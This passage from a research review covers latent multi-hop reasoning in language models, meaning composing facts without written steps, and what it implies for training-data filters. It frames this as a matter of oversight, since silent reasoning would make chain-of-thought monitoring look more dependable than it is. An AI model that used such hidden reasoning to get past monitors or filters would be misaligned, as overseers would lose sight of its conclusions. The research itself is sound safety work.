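The fourth experiment shows that models can combine separately learned facts in at least some cases. If the researchers had stopped after the first experiment, they might have concluded that models cannot do this at all. The first experiment therefore shows how easily the kind of spurious failure that Balesni and colleagues warn about could mislead researchers.

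The researchers were mainly concerned with the oversight of AI systems. If models had to write out any complex reasoning, a monitor could read it and catch plans to cause harm. A test that wrongly suggested models can't reason silently would therefore make such monitoring look more dependable than it is. It could also mislead a developer testing a filter that removes explicit statements of a conclusion. If the developer used invented couples, the model's immediate answers would be no better than chance, and the developer might decide that deleting the conclusions was enough.

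The failure also occurs with real-world facts. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on natural two-hop questions. For each model, they kept only questions whose two facts it knew and dropped those it could answer with part of the question missing. Many of the models scored zero in most question categories when they answered without written steps, but most had some success in at least half of the categories when they wrote out the steps. The researchers could not rule out that models had memorised some answers, so some of the successes without written steps may not be composition.

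None of the four experiments reproduces what happens after filtering, when a model learns both facts from separate documents in pretraining and never sees the conclusion. One reason the researchers give to expect similar behaviour is that the reversal curse appears in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. But pretraining can present a fact in far more varied contexts than 30 templates do. In the first experiment, each bridge entity appeared in only two single-hop facts and at most one two-hop question, and the models went through the data once. The researchers acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to combine facts instead of memorising the answers they saw.

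## How much training exposure composition requires

Balesni and colleagues suspected that their models had seen too few combinations to learn to combine facts. To measure how much exposure is needed, several groups have trained small networks from scratch on invented facts and varied the number of combinations in the training data.

### Composition long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network on facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 relations to others, and the training data included all 40,000 of the resulting single-hop facts. It also included many two-hop facts, of the form "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The researchers built these from only 95% of the single-hop facts, so the other 5% never appeared in a combination.

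After about 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised its training data with over 99% accuracy, but it had never got more than 9.2% of unseen combinations right. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on unseen combinations became nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Even after 2 million steps, however, the network could not combine two facts that had each appeared in training only on their own.

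Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. In this run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop facts for every single-hop fact used in them. Memorising everything means storing 38,000 single-hop and 273,600 two-hop facts, or 311,600. A network that composes needs at most two copies of each single-hop fact, or 76,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also includes a penalty on large parameters, and this penalty gradually favours the solution that stores less. A stronger penalty made the network switch to composing sooner, which is consistent with this explanation.

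A higher ratio of two-hop to single-hop facts also sped up the switch. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities at the same ratio had no such effect. Each fact could be followed by 19 others on average, so the training data stated about 95% of all possible combinations at a ratio of 18, and about 38% at a ratio of 7.2. But ordinary text probably doesn't come close to that for most facts.

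Some kinds of combination need less exposure. The network could compare two entities on an attribute such as age even when the facts it needed had never appeared in a comparison during training. In a harder version, the researchers withheld some entities' values and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The network compared these entities with each other at 99.3% accuracy and had inferred most of the missing values.

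### Which of the two facts needs the exposure

Wang's composition test joined two facts that had both appeared only alone, so it could not show which of them caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the cases, using a network and a set of facts of the same size. Call a fact *composed* if the training data used it in at least one two-hop question, and *isolated* if the data only stated it alone. That gives four kinds of test question, or splits:

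| Split | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Composed | Composed | Succeeds after memorisation |
| Test-OI | Isolated | Composed | Succeeds after still more training |
| Test-IO | Composed | Isolated | Fails |
| Test-OO | Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

I stands for in-distribution and O for out-of-distribution. The held-out couples in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment belong in the last row because neither fact about them was part of a training composition.

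A fact's position in the training compositions also matters. Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain facts as the second hop, but kept questions that used them as the first. The network then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, but did no worse on other questions. Partway through training, it was also more accurate on questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop. This is probably because the network looks up the second fact in its later layers, which store only the facts that training required there.

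The network succeeded with an isolated first fact only under some training conditions. It did so when 5% of facts were isolated, as in the main experiment, and when the researchers raised this to 20%, but not at 50% or 70%. It also failed if the training data left out the plain statements of the composed facts. Ye and colleagues defend the low share of isolated facts as realistic because most things in a real corpus probably appear in richly connected contexts, but they did not measure whether this is true of web text.

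On three-hop questions too, the network could handle an isolated fact only when it came first. A network of 1.5 billion parameters went through the same phases, though its accuracy with isolated first facts fluctuated a lot. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for real language models, which hold far richer knowledge. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also describes such generalisation as hard for ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a network that reuses its layers in a loop.

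### The cost of longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a network needs as questions chain more facts together. They invented 500 people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to 20 people in the tier above, through relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". They trained the network on every person's profile and a random sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions outside the sample.

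Every question starts from one of the 100 people in the bottom tier, so there are 100 × 20^*k* possible *k*-hop questions. The table gives the smallest training set, among the sizes the researchers tried, that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
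| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions required by about ten, but the exact factor is uncertain because the researchers tried only a few dataset sizes, none below 20,000. Accuracy rose abruptly, from 4.9% with 100,000 three-hop questions to 94.6% with 200,000. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the requirement also grew with each hop, from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000.

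The amount of training data needed grows more with the number of ways to combine relations than with the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. That restriction leaves 20 × 20 = 400 possible sequences of relations, the same number as in the two-hop task.

Teaching the easier questions first also helped. After training on two-hop and then three-hop questions, the network needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about a ninth of the original amount. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped only a little.

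Longer chains need deeper networks too. On the smaller dataset, a three-layer network scored 96% on two-hop questions but 38% on four-hop questions, for which five layers were enough to reach 95%. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers *L*:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the numerical precision in bits, *d* is the width of the network and *H* is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The proof assumes that which words these heads attend to does not depend on the person the question starts from. For the small GPT-2 design at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound is uninformative for a chain of four facts. It shows only that a network of fixed size cannot handle chains of unlimited length in the worst case.

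Neither starting from a pretrained GPT-2 nor using networks of up to 770 million parameters lowered the amount of training required. There were so many training questions that nearly every fact in the test must have appeared in some of them, so these requirements apply to facts already used in composition during training, the easiest case in Ye's table. The results suggest that a model is much less likely to state a filtered conclusion in an immediate answer if the conclusion rests on four harmless facts rather than two.

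### Exposed and restricted people

The experiments so far used bare symbols or rigid templates. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used biographies of 100,000 invented people, which are closer to ordinary text. Each person has a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might be "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" The bridge entity is the friend, Delia Crane.

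The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. They trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) on five paraphrased biographies of every person. For the exposed group, they added text that in most versions combined facts. For the restricted group, they used only the biographies, and no one in that group appeared in the combined text, even as the link between two facts.

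The researchers tried nine kinds of added text. One restated single facts as labelled records, with fields for the person, the relation and the value. In the other eight, two-hop text made up 70% of the training mix and was written as sentences, records or both. Some of these versions named the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and some left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). They then fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the restricted group.

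They repeated everything with a network of the same size built from the components of Meta's Llama 3. The table shows the share of correct answers for both designs, with GPT-2 first.

| Text added for the exposed group | Two-hop questions, exposed people | Single facts, restricted people |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fact records | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.91 |
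| Sentences, bridge named | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| Records, bridge left out | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.99 |
| Records, bridge named | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Records, both forms | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Sentences, both forms | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.95 |
| Sentences and records, both forms | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| All of the above | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.94 |

On two-hop questions about restricted people, GPT-2 scored 0.01 or 0.02 with every kind of text, and the Llama-style network never scored above 0.02. Missing knowledge is part of the reason in some runs, where the records crowded out the biographies and GPT-2 recalled fewer than half of the restricted group's single facts, but it cannot be the main reason. With single-fact records, GPT-2 recalled 97% of those facts and still scored 0.01. When Karmim and colleagues looked only at questions whose two facts the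 network knew, the success rate for restricted people was zero with every kind of text, a compositionality gap of 100%.

Text that named the bridge, Delia Crane, did not help by itself. When her name is in the sentence, the network can predict Ashford from it without connecting Ashford with Marcus. This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B could answer two-hop questions when both facts shared a document. Their model was far larger and already pretrained, which may explain the difference.

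The 0.76 score for exposed people is weaker evidence of composition than it looks. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the two-hop text in pretraining covered the test people too. That text probably stated that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford, so the network could have reproduced the answer without combining two facts. The same network answered only 60% of the questions whose two facts it had learned, which is odd if it was composing, since having learned both facts should make composition easier. Scores on three-hop questions, which no added text covered, stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught the network associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

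The better evidence that exposure can produce real composition therefore comes from Wang and Ye, whose networks answered questions that no training text had answered. Karmim and colleagues add the restricted group. The network could recall these people's ordinary biographies but still could not combine their facts.

Model size made no difference within the range Karmim and colleagues tested. GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters recalled 93–94% of the restricted group's single facts and scored 0.01 on two-hop questions. The pretraining data for these runs contained no two-hop text, so the results do not show whether a larger model could learn composition from the exposed group and apply it to the restricted group. Karmim and colleagues argue that it could not, because extra parameters do not supply missing training examples, but they did not have the computing budget to test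 this.

They acknowledge other limits. They used only two relations between people and one mixing ratio for each kind of text, and they did not try other training methods such as reinforcement learning. Most importantly, their invented corpus keeps related facts apart, so it cannot be used to test whether long documents that mention those facts together, as biographies do, have the same effect as the two-hop text. If they do, few well-documented people in a web corpus would resemble the restricted group.

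### Exposure without combination

Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent composition requires exposure to combinations in pretraining. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports a counterexample from the same kind of symbolic task that Wang used, with 200 entities and 20 relations. The training data included every single-hop fact twice, the second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. The network then learned to combine facts it had seen only in isolation, and did so with complete accuracy.

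Three changes to the training data show what this result depended on. When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network could not combine them. When the new format included all the composed facts but only some of the isolated ones, the network partly succeeded. Without any two-hop examples, it failed even on the composed facts. It seems that the network first has to learn composition from some facts, and that the shared format then extends this ability to the others.

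On Wang's original set of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% before training ended. Ordinary prose does not use placeholders, and the experiment does not show whether anything in natural text has the same effect. But it does show that a model may be able to combine a fact with others even if that fact never appears in a combination in the training data.

### What this suggests for a filter

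These experiments used small networks and did not test filters, but they suggest that text combining a fact with others may matter as much for filtering as text that states the fact.

For the question about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, an explicit-statement filter would delete sentences saying that the song's performer was married to Yoko Ono. It would keep a sentence saying that the writer of *In His Own Write*, a book by Lennon, was married to Ono, because that sentence doesn't state the unwanted conclusion. But the sentence uses Lennon's marriage as a second hop, which is the exposure that Ye's networks needed. The more text a corpus contains about the bridge entity, here Lennon, the more such sentences a filter is likely to keep. Obscure facts would have less of this exposure, so a model would be less likely to combine them in an immediate answer.

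A developer could in principle use this by deleting combinations of facts from the training data and keeping the single facts. The model could still recall whom Lennon married, so this might remove less harmless knowledge than a topic filter would. But it would also recall the other fact, as Karmim's networks did for the restricted group, and could probably still combine the two by writing out the steps. Facts that naturally appear together in the training data might also provide the exposure that the filter was meant to remove.

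A filter could instead delete one of the single facts, but a model may work out the missing fact from text that depends on it. Ye and colleagues removed the plain statements of some facts but kept two-hop questions that depended on them. The network worked out the missing facts at about the same time as it learned to compose. In the earlier example, a filter might delete every sentence saying that Russ is married to Hay but keep sentences about where Russ's spouse was born and what she does. If other text names Hay and describes the same person, a model might recover the marriage. The plain statements that remain appear to be essential, because when the researchers removed those of all composed facts, the network recovered some of the facts early in training and then lost them, even as it kept improving at two-hop questions.

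## What happens inside the network on a two-hop question

Small networks trained from scratch fail on two-hop questions when the second fact was never combined with another fact in training, but they often succeed when this is true only of the first fact. To explain this difference, researchers have examined what a network computes between reading a question and answering it. Their findings are also relevant to choosing which of the two facts a filter should remove.

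### From *Imagine* to Yoko Ono

When the network processes the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word at every layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The rest of the layer processes each word separately and seems to supply many of the stored facts. The network predicts the next word from the last word's hidden state at the top layer.

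People can't read a hidden state directly, so researchers have to decode it. With the logit lens, they apply the network's final output step to a state from a middle layer, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. With Patchscopes, they copy the state into a second prompt, which lists names followed by short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained information about him. Neither method shows that the network uses this information. To test that, researchers replace the state with another one and see whether the answer changes.

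Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used these methods on six models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and dropped those that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, questions of this kind typically went through three stages when the model answered correctly:

1. By about layer 9, the state at the song's title encodes Lennon, the bridge entity.
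2. Around layer 10, information needed for the answer moves from the title to the last word of the prompt.
3. By about layer 14, the state at the last word encodes Yoko Ono.

These are averages over the questions in which Biran and colleagues could detect each stage. They could read the bridge entity at the first position in only 46% of the correctly answered questions, and the answer at the last word in 74%. Part of the evidence for the transfer is that blocking attention between the two positions in seven neighbouring layers often changed the answer. The researchers note that their decoding methods are approximate and that models probably also reach answers in other ways.

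They also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later in these cases, although in one the difference was only 0.2 layers. They suspected that the network often identified the bridge too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the computation, so that the state passed through the layers between again. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which word's state they copied.

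That range overstates what a usable method could achieve, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. Late arrival also can't explain every failure. In 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong, the researchers could read the right answer at the last word, so the network had apparently computed it but did not output it.

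### Two routes to the same answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and mapped how these patterns influence one another. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" activated a pattern for Texas, which combined with a pattern for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

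Changing the bridge changed the answer in the expected way, which is stronger evidence than only reading the network's internal state. But Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operated alongside the two-hop route, so a correct answer can rest on both at once. If a filter removed the text that teaches one of them, the other might still be enough to produce the answer.

### An answer already formed

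Zhang and colleagues studied how training produces such a route in an eight-layer network trained on invented symbols, because commercial models are too large and their training data too obscure for this purpose. The training data had the same design as in the experiments on training exposure, with a small share of facts that appeared only in isolation. Each question consisted of three symbols, equivalent to "*Imagine*, performer, spouse".

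Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the bridge entity at the second symbol by layer 5. In later layers, the probability of the answer began to rise at the third symbol. Early in training, while the network was still memorising, the answer became probable even though the bridge was not clearly readable, which suggests that the network was recalling whole two-hop facts.

They next tested whether the network represented an entity the same way regardless of which question led to it. In the running example, Lennon both performed *Imagine* and wrote *In His Own Write*. Suppose one puts the layer-5 state from "*In His Own Write*, writer" into the question about *Imagine*. If both states represent Lennon in the same way, the network should still answer "Yoko Ono".

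Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps using facts from training combinations began to work at about the time the network learned to answer new questions about those facts. Later, swaps using isolated facts also began to work, and as they did, accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact rose, eventually passing 80%. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was using it. To make sure that the third symbol's state did not already contain the answer, the researchers replaced it with the state from a question with a different answer.

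The first lookup therefore works for isolated facts once their representations match those of other facts, but the second still fails because of how the network learns single facts. When it trains on "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers are enough to find Yoko Ono, so the upper layers only have to convert a state that already represents her into an output. They aren't trained to find her from a state that represents Lennon. But in a two-hop question, the network doesn't identify Lennon until layer 5, so the upper layers must do the second lookup.

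Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they checked how well a linear formula could predict the final state at the last symbol from its state at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single-hop facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer, but much worse for two-hop questions.

The researchers then blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. With single-hop facts, cutting the last symbol off from the entity in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, but doing so in layers 6–8 made little difference. With two-hop questions, cutting the last symbol off from the bridge in layers 6–8 reduced accuracy almost to zero, while doing so in the lower layers had almost no effect. The network thus looked up the same kind of fact in different layers, depending on whether the fact answered the whole question or only its second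 half.

### Two ways to repair the second lookup

If the upper layers fail because they had too little training on the isolated facts, training them on those facts should help. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6–8 of the finished network on each isolated fact, using layer-5 states for the entity and the relation instead of the symbols. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the network's other abilities. None of the added examples was a two-hop question about an isolated fact. Accuracy still rose substantially on the questions that had always failed. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. This supports the diagnosis, because the network already stored the facts and lacked them only where the second lookup could use them.

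The other remedy changes the network's design so that the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four. The input in effect passes through the same four layers twice, so whatever the network learns about a fact on the first pass is available on the second. Sharing layers also pushes the network to represent Lennon in much the same way whether his name is in the input or the network has inferred his identity. The similarity between these two representations was 0.81 with shared layers and about 0 without, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

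With shared layers, the network answered 97% of questions whose second fact was isolated. For questions with two isolated facts, the main results give 84% but an appendix gives about 60%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. On real facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language, the corresponding scores were 79% and 66%. The researchers chose these from densely connected facts around 100 people, because most real collections contain too few combinations. One existing set of multi-hop questions has about 0.5 two-hop facts per single-hop fact, compared with 7.2 in the training data here.

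A further experiment shows that the second lookup needs both a fact stored in the upper layers and a bridge representation in a form those layers can use. The researchers trained the top four layers on all the single-hop facts, using the network's input vectors for the symbols. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but it fell to about 6% when only the first was isolated and reached only 4% when both were.

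A developer who switches to a shared-layer design can also lose the protection of filtering without changing the data. The old model may have missed a filtered conclusion only because its upper layers could not look up the second fact, which the new design might allow.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the bridge often does not become readable in an earlier layer than the answer, although it would if the network always found the bridge first. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with real questions of two to four hops. For each question, they compared the earliest layer where the first bridge entity was readable at the starting item with the earliest layer where the final answer was readable at the end of the question.

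On Llama 3's four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. On its two-hop questions, the order was the expected one, with the bridge at layer 4.6 and the answer at 10.1. The paper's main text accordingly reports no inversion for two hops. But these averages hide a lot of variation. Among questions where both items were readable, Llama 3's answer came first in the following shares:

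| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues propose that a network's early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in the deeper layers selects the relevant ones. An early hint of the answer can then influence the final choice even if the network hasn't yet found the bridge. They conclude that the network does not simply complete one hop after another.

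Some of the early readings may be errors, because decoding a state from an early layer can produce almost random text, and common names of countries and cities will sometimes match the answer by coincidence. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least related to the question, the answer still appeared first on Llama 3's four-hop questions, but only by 0.2 layers with one version of this filter and 0.8 with another. In GPT-J, the answer did not appear first on average by the same comparison. A readable answer may also come from a shortcut. The researchers selected questions whose individual facts the model could recall, but its training data may also have mentioned the starting entity and the answer together.

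To test whether early recall affected the output, researchers disturbed the internal states at different words. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the starting item did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disturbing the starting item had the larger effect. This suggests that weaker models rely more on early associations, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Hop-by-hop reasoning is still one route that networks use, but a filter that blocks it may leave the associations in place.

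### A direct link built from separate facts

A model can learn to associate the two ends of a chain even if no training document mentions both. The identity bridge, the training task that maps each bridge entity to itself, makes composition work. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* proposes that this is because the network learns to go straight from the first item to the answer, rather than passing the bridge entity from one lookup to the next.

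In the synthetic example, the network learns that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. With the identity task, it learns to answer the input "Hay" with either "Hay" or "Showing", depending on the question. Training tends to favour parameters that reuse the same structure, so the pattern that makes "Hay" a more likely output for Russ also makes "Showing" more likely. For a one-layer network with one relation per hop, the researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that composition succeeds with the identity task and fails without it. One layer cannot do two lookups in sequence, so the network must be linking Russ directly to Showing.

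Such a link works best when each person leads to only one answer. If Russ has a spouse, an employer and a teacher, all born in different cities, a general association between Russ and a city isn't enough to determine which city is correct. Consistent with this, several network designs were almost perfect with one first relation, and all became less accurate as the number rose to nine. Smaller starting parameters or a stronger penalty on large parameters restored much of the lost accuracy. The states for "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" then became more alike, as they would if the network were using the bridge.

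The researchers also looked for direct links in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single-hop facts and then left the first relation out of a question, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The prompt makes little sense, but the probability of the author's birthplace rose, especially when the model could answer the full question correctly. Shortcut tests often discard a question if the model can answer it with a part missing, so they may exclude answers that the model derived from two separate facts and underestimate what it can still infer after filtering.

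*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) gives a related account in which the order of learning matters. Russ and Hay resemble each other because both can lead to the output "Hay", so what the network learns about Hay can transfer to Russ. The paper proves, for a simplified network, that this transfer occurs if the network learns everything together or learns the resemblance first. The transfer fails if the network learns the resemblance last.

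### Why a new fact may combine with a familiar one

Llama 3 8B could not combine two facts about invented couples, but it sometimes named the creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation. If the model has already used a fact about a programming language as a second hop during pretraining, its upper layers can look that fact up. Fine-tuning then only has to add a first fact, which the lower layers can handle.

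Feng and colleagues' results with frozen layers fit this explanation. But their model partly succeeded with newly learned mayors, which no training text had combined with other facts, so previous use can't be the only way to make a fact available in the late layers.

Another possible explanation is that the bridge entity has to be familiar. In the mayor experiment, the new fact was about a real city. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that an isolated first fact becomes usable because other facts lead to the same bridge entity and help give it a consistent representation. Each of their entities was the target of about 20 facts. In the training data about the invented couples, only Russ's marriage led to Hay.

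| Experiment | Bridge entity | Second fact | Immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented couples | New | New, never combined | At chance |
| New mayors | Familiar | New, never combined | Better than chance |
| Favourite languages | Familiar | Familiar, probably combined | About 20% correct |

Familiarity with the bridge entity can explain all three results, and previous use of the second fact can explain the first and third. Neither explanation fits easily with Xu and colleagues' proof, because Llama learned about the programming languages long before it learned which fictional person preferred which one. A similar order fails in their simplified network, where some parts stay fixed during the later stage of training. The proof may not apply to large pretrained models. The identity bridge alone probably does not explain the difference, since a model that can repeat the name of a programming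 language can presumably repeat "Hay" too.

The most useful missing experiment would keep Hay unfamiliar but use her birthplace as the second hop from something other than Russ. For example, the training data could say that Hay wrote an invented book and that the book's author was born in Showing, without connecting Russ to Showing. If Llama could then answer where Russ's spouse was born, this would support the idea that previous use matters. A comparison group should be trained on equally many plain statements about Hay, including her authorship and her birthplace, to rule out familiarity alone as the cause of any improvement. Another group's training data could combine Russ's marriage with some other fact and leave Hay's birthplace isolated. If the explanation is right, this group would still fail.

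Researchers could also look for the effect in a model with public pretraining data. They would count how often each second fact appears in a combination and test whether that count predicts success on two-hop questions. They would compare only facts that are stated on their own equally often, since the model would otherwise do better on well-known facts regardless of how often they appear in combinations.

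### Which link to remove

If previous use matters, a common fact poses more risk as the second link than as the first. Once the upper layers can look up where a famous singer was born, the model may be able to say where someone's spouse was born whenever it learns that the person is married to her. Deleting her birthplace from the training data would break all of these chains, but it would also remove many useful pages, and the model might still reconstruct the birthplace from statements that depend on it.

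Suppose the developer wants to hide the birthplace of an obscure man's famous wife. Deleting the few pages that mention the marriage would remove much less data than deleting every page that gives her birthplace, and it would also prevent the model from joining the two facts in a chain of thought. If the man is famous and his wife is little known, the developer should delete the pages that give her birthplace instead.

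In both cases the rarer fact is easier to delete. The internal evidence is mainly useful for deciding which chains to deal with first, which are those that end in a fact the model already uses in many combinations. After deleting a link, the developer would still need to test the full question. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered some multi-hop questions correctly even after researchers had removed the first fact from the network.

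## Inferring an unstated fact from many scattered hints

A corpus may imply a fact only through thousands of hints, each too weak to reveal it alone, so a filter can't hide the fact by deleting any one of them. A model trained on these hints may still be able to infer the fact.

### A hidden value and two kinds of text

*Connecting the Dots* defines inductive out-of-context reasoning in terms of a hidden value, such as the identity of a city known only by a code. One rule generates training documents from this value, and another generates test questions in a different form. The model trains on the documents, then answers the questions without the documents in its prompt. For example, the documents might give the city's distance from other places, and a question might ask what people eat there. The model can do well only if it has inferred which city the code refers to.

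In a chain, the training data contains the answer. The sentence about Hay's birthplace, for instance, contains "Showing". In the city example, no document connects the code with the city's name, and no single document is necessary. The model has to find one value that fits all the documents.

A language model that can't chain two facts may still be able to infer a fact from many hints. It can predict each of the two facts without the other, so training doesn't reward combining them. But representing a city known only by a code name as Paris improves the model's predictions of every distance to that city, so ordinary training may favour that representation.

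Research on out-of-context reasoning began with facts that the training data stated outright. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, then asked the models to reply as those chatbots. One description, for example, said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. When the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, such as by the company that created it, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best score was 9%.

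Another of their experiments was closer to induction. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also repeated one of the two descriptions without naming a source. It never stated which source was more reliable. When one source matched the repeated description 75% of the time, GPT-3 adopted that source's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots, apparently having inferred which source to trust.

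### Locating a city from its distances

The city experiment used Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers gave each a code name such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the distance from each coded city to known cities. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not pick a close neighbour.

A small flat map shows why distances are enough. Put town A at (0, 0) and town B at (14, 0), measured in kilometres, and suppose the unknown place is 13 km from A and 15 km from B. Then

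*x*² + *y*² = 169 and (*x* − 14)² + *y*² = 225

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 196 − 28*x* = 56, so *x* = 5 and *y* is either 12 or −12. If a third town at (0, 12) is 5 km away, only (5, 12) remains, because (5, −12) is about 24.5 km from that town. Each distance alone would allow any point on a circle around the town it is measured from.

The same method works on a globe, even if the distances are slightly wrong. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. With distances to 500 cities in all directions, these errors largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 10 km by a rough calculation.

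The training set had 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each coded city. The paper's abstract describes the data as only distances, but about half of the examples gave compass directions, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Directions make the problem easier. On the small map, knowing that the place was north of A would have ruled out the second candidate without a third town. Every example also began with an instruction that the code numbers stood for real cities and that the model had access to their names, so the model only had to work out which city each code meant.

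The researchers trained ten GPT-3.5 models, each with different code names. When asked to name the city without writing out their reasoning, the models were right 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. They also did better than the untrained model on multiple-choice questions with difficult alternatives, such as Paris among other large French cities. When asked to pick a local food from five options, with the wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%. Answering that question requires inferring the city and then connecting its country to its food.

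The five cities were favourable cases because they were large and well known. In earlier trials with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 concluded that it was Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, so the data should have been precise enough to separate them. The researchers attribute the error to a bias from pretraining towards famous places, and they chose the five cities to get around it. The model could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. This suggests that a model trained on filtered data is more likely to infer a prominent fact than an obscure one that fits the hints better.

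### Coins, functions, mixtures and parity

The other four experiments varied what the model had to infer and how much each example revealed.

| Task | Hidden value | What one training example usually shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city behind a code | Distance or direction to one known city | 25,225 |
| Coins | The chance of heads | One toss | 6,000 |
| Functions | A rule such as *x* − 1 | The output for one input | 96,000 |
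| Mixtures | Which two of five rules are in use | Three inputs and outputs from one rule | 6,000 |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd | 32,000 |

In the coin task, each model saw tosses of four coins: two fair, one biased towards heads, and one equally biased towards tails. The bias was 70% for half of the models and 80% for the other half. GPT-3.5 usually learned which side a biased coin favoured but could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4, the larger model, did well at both.

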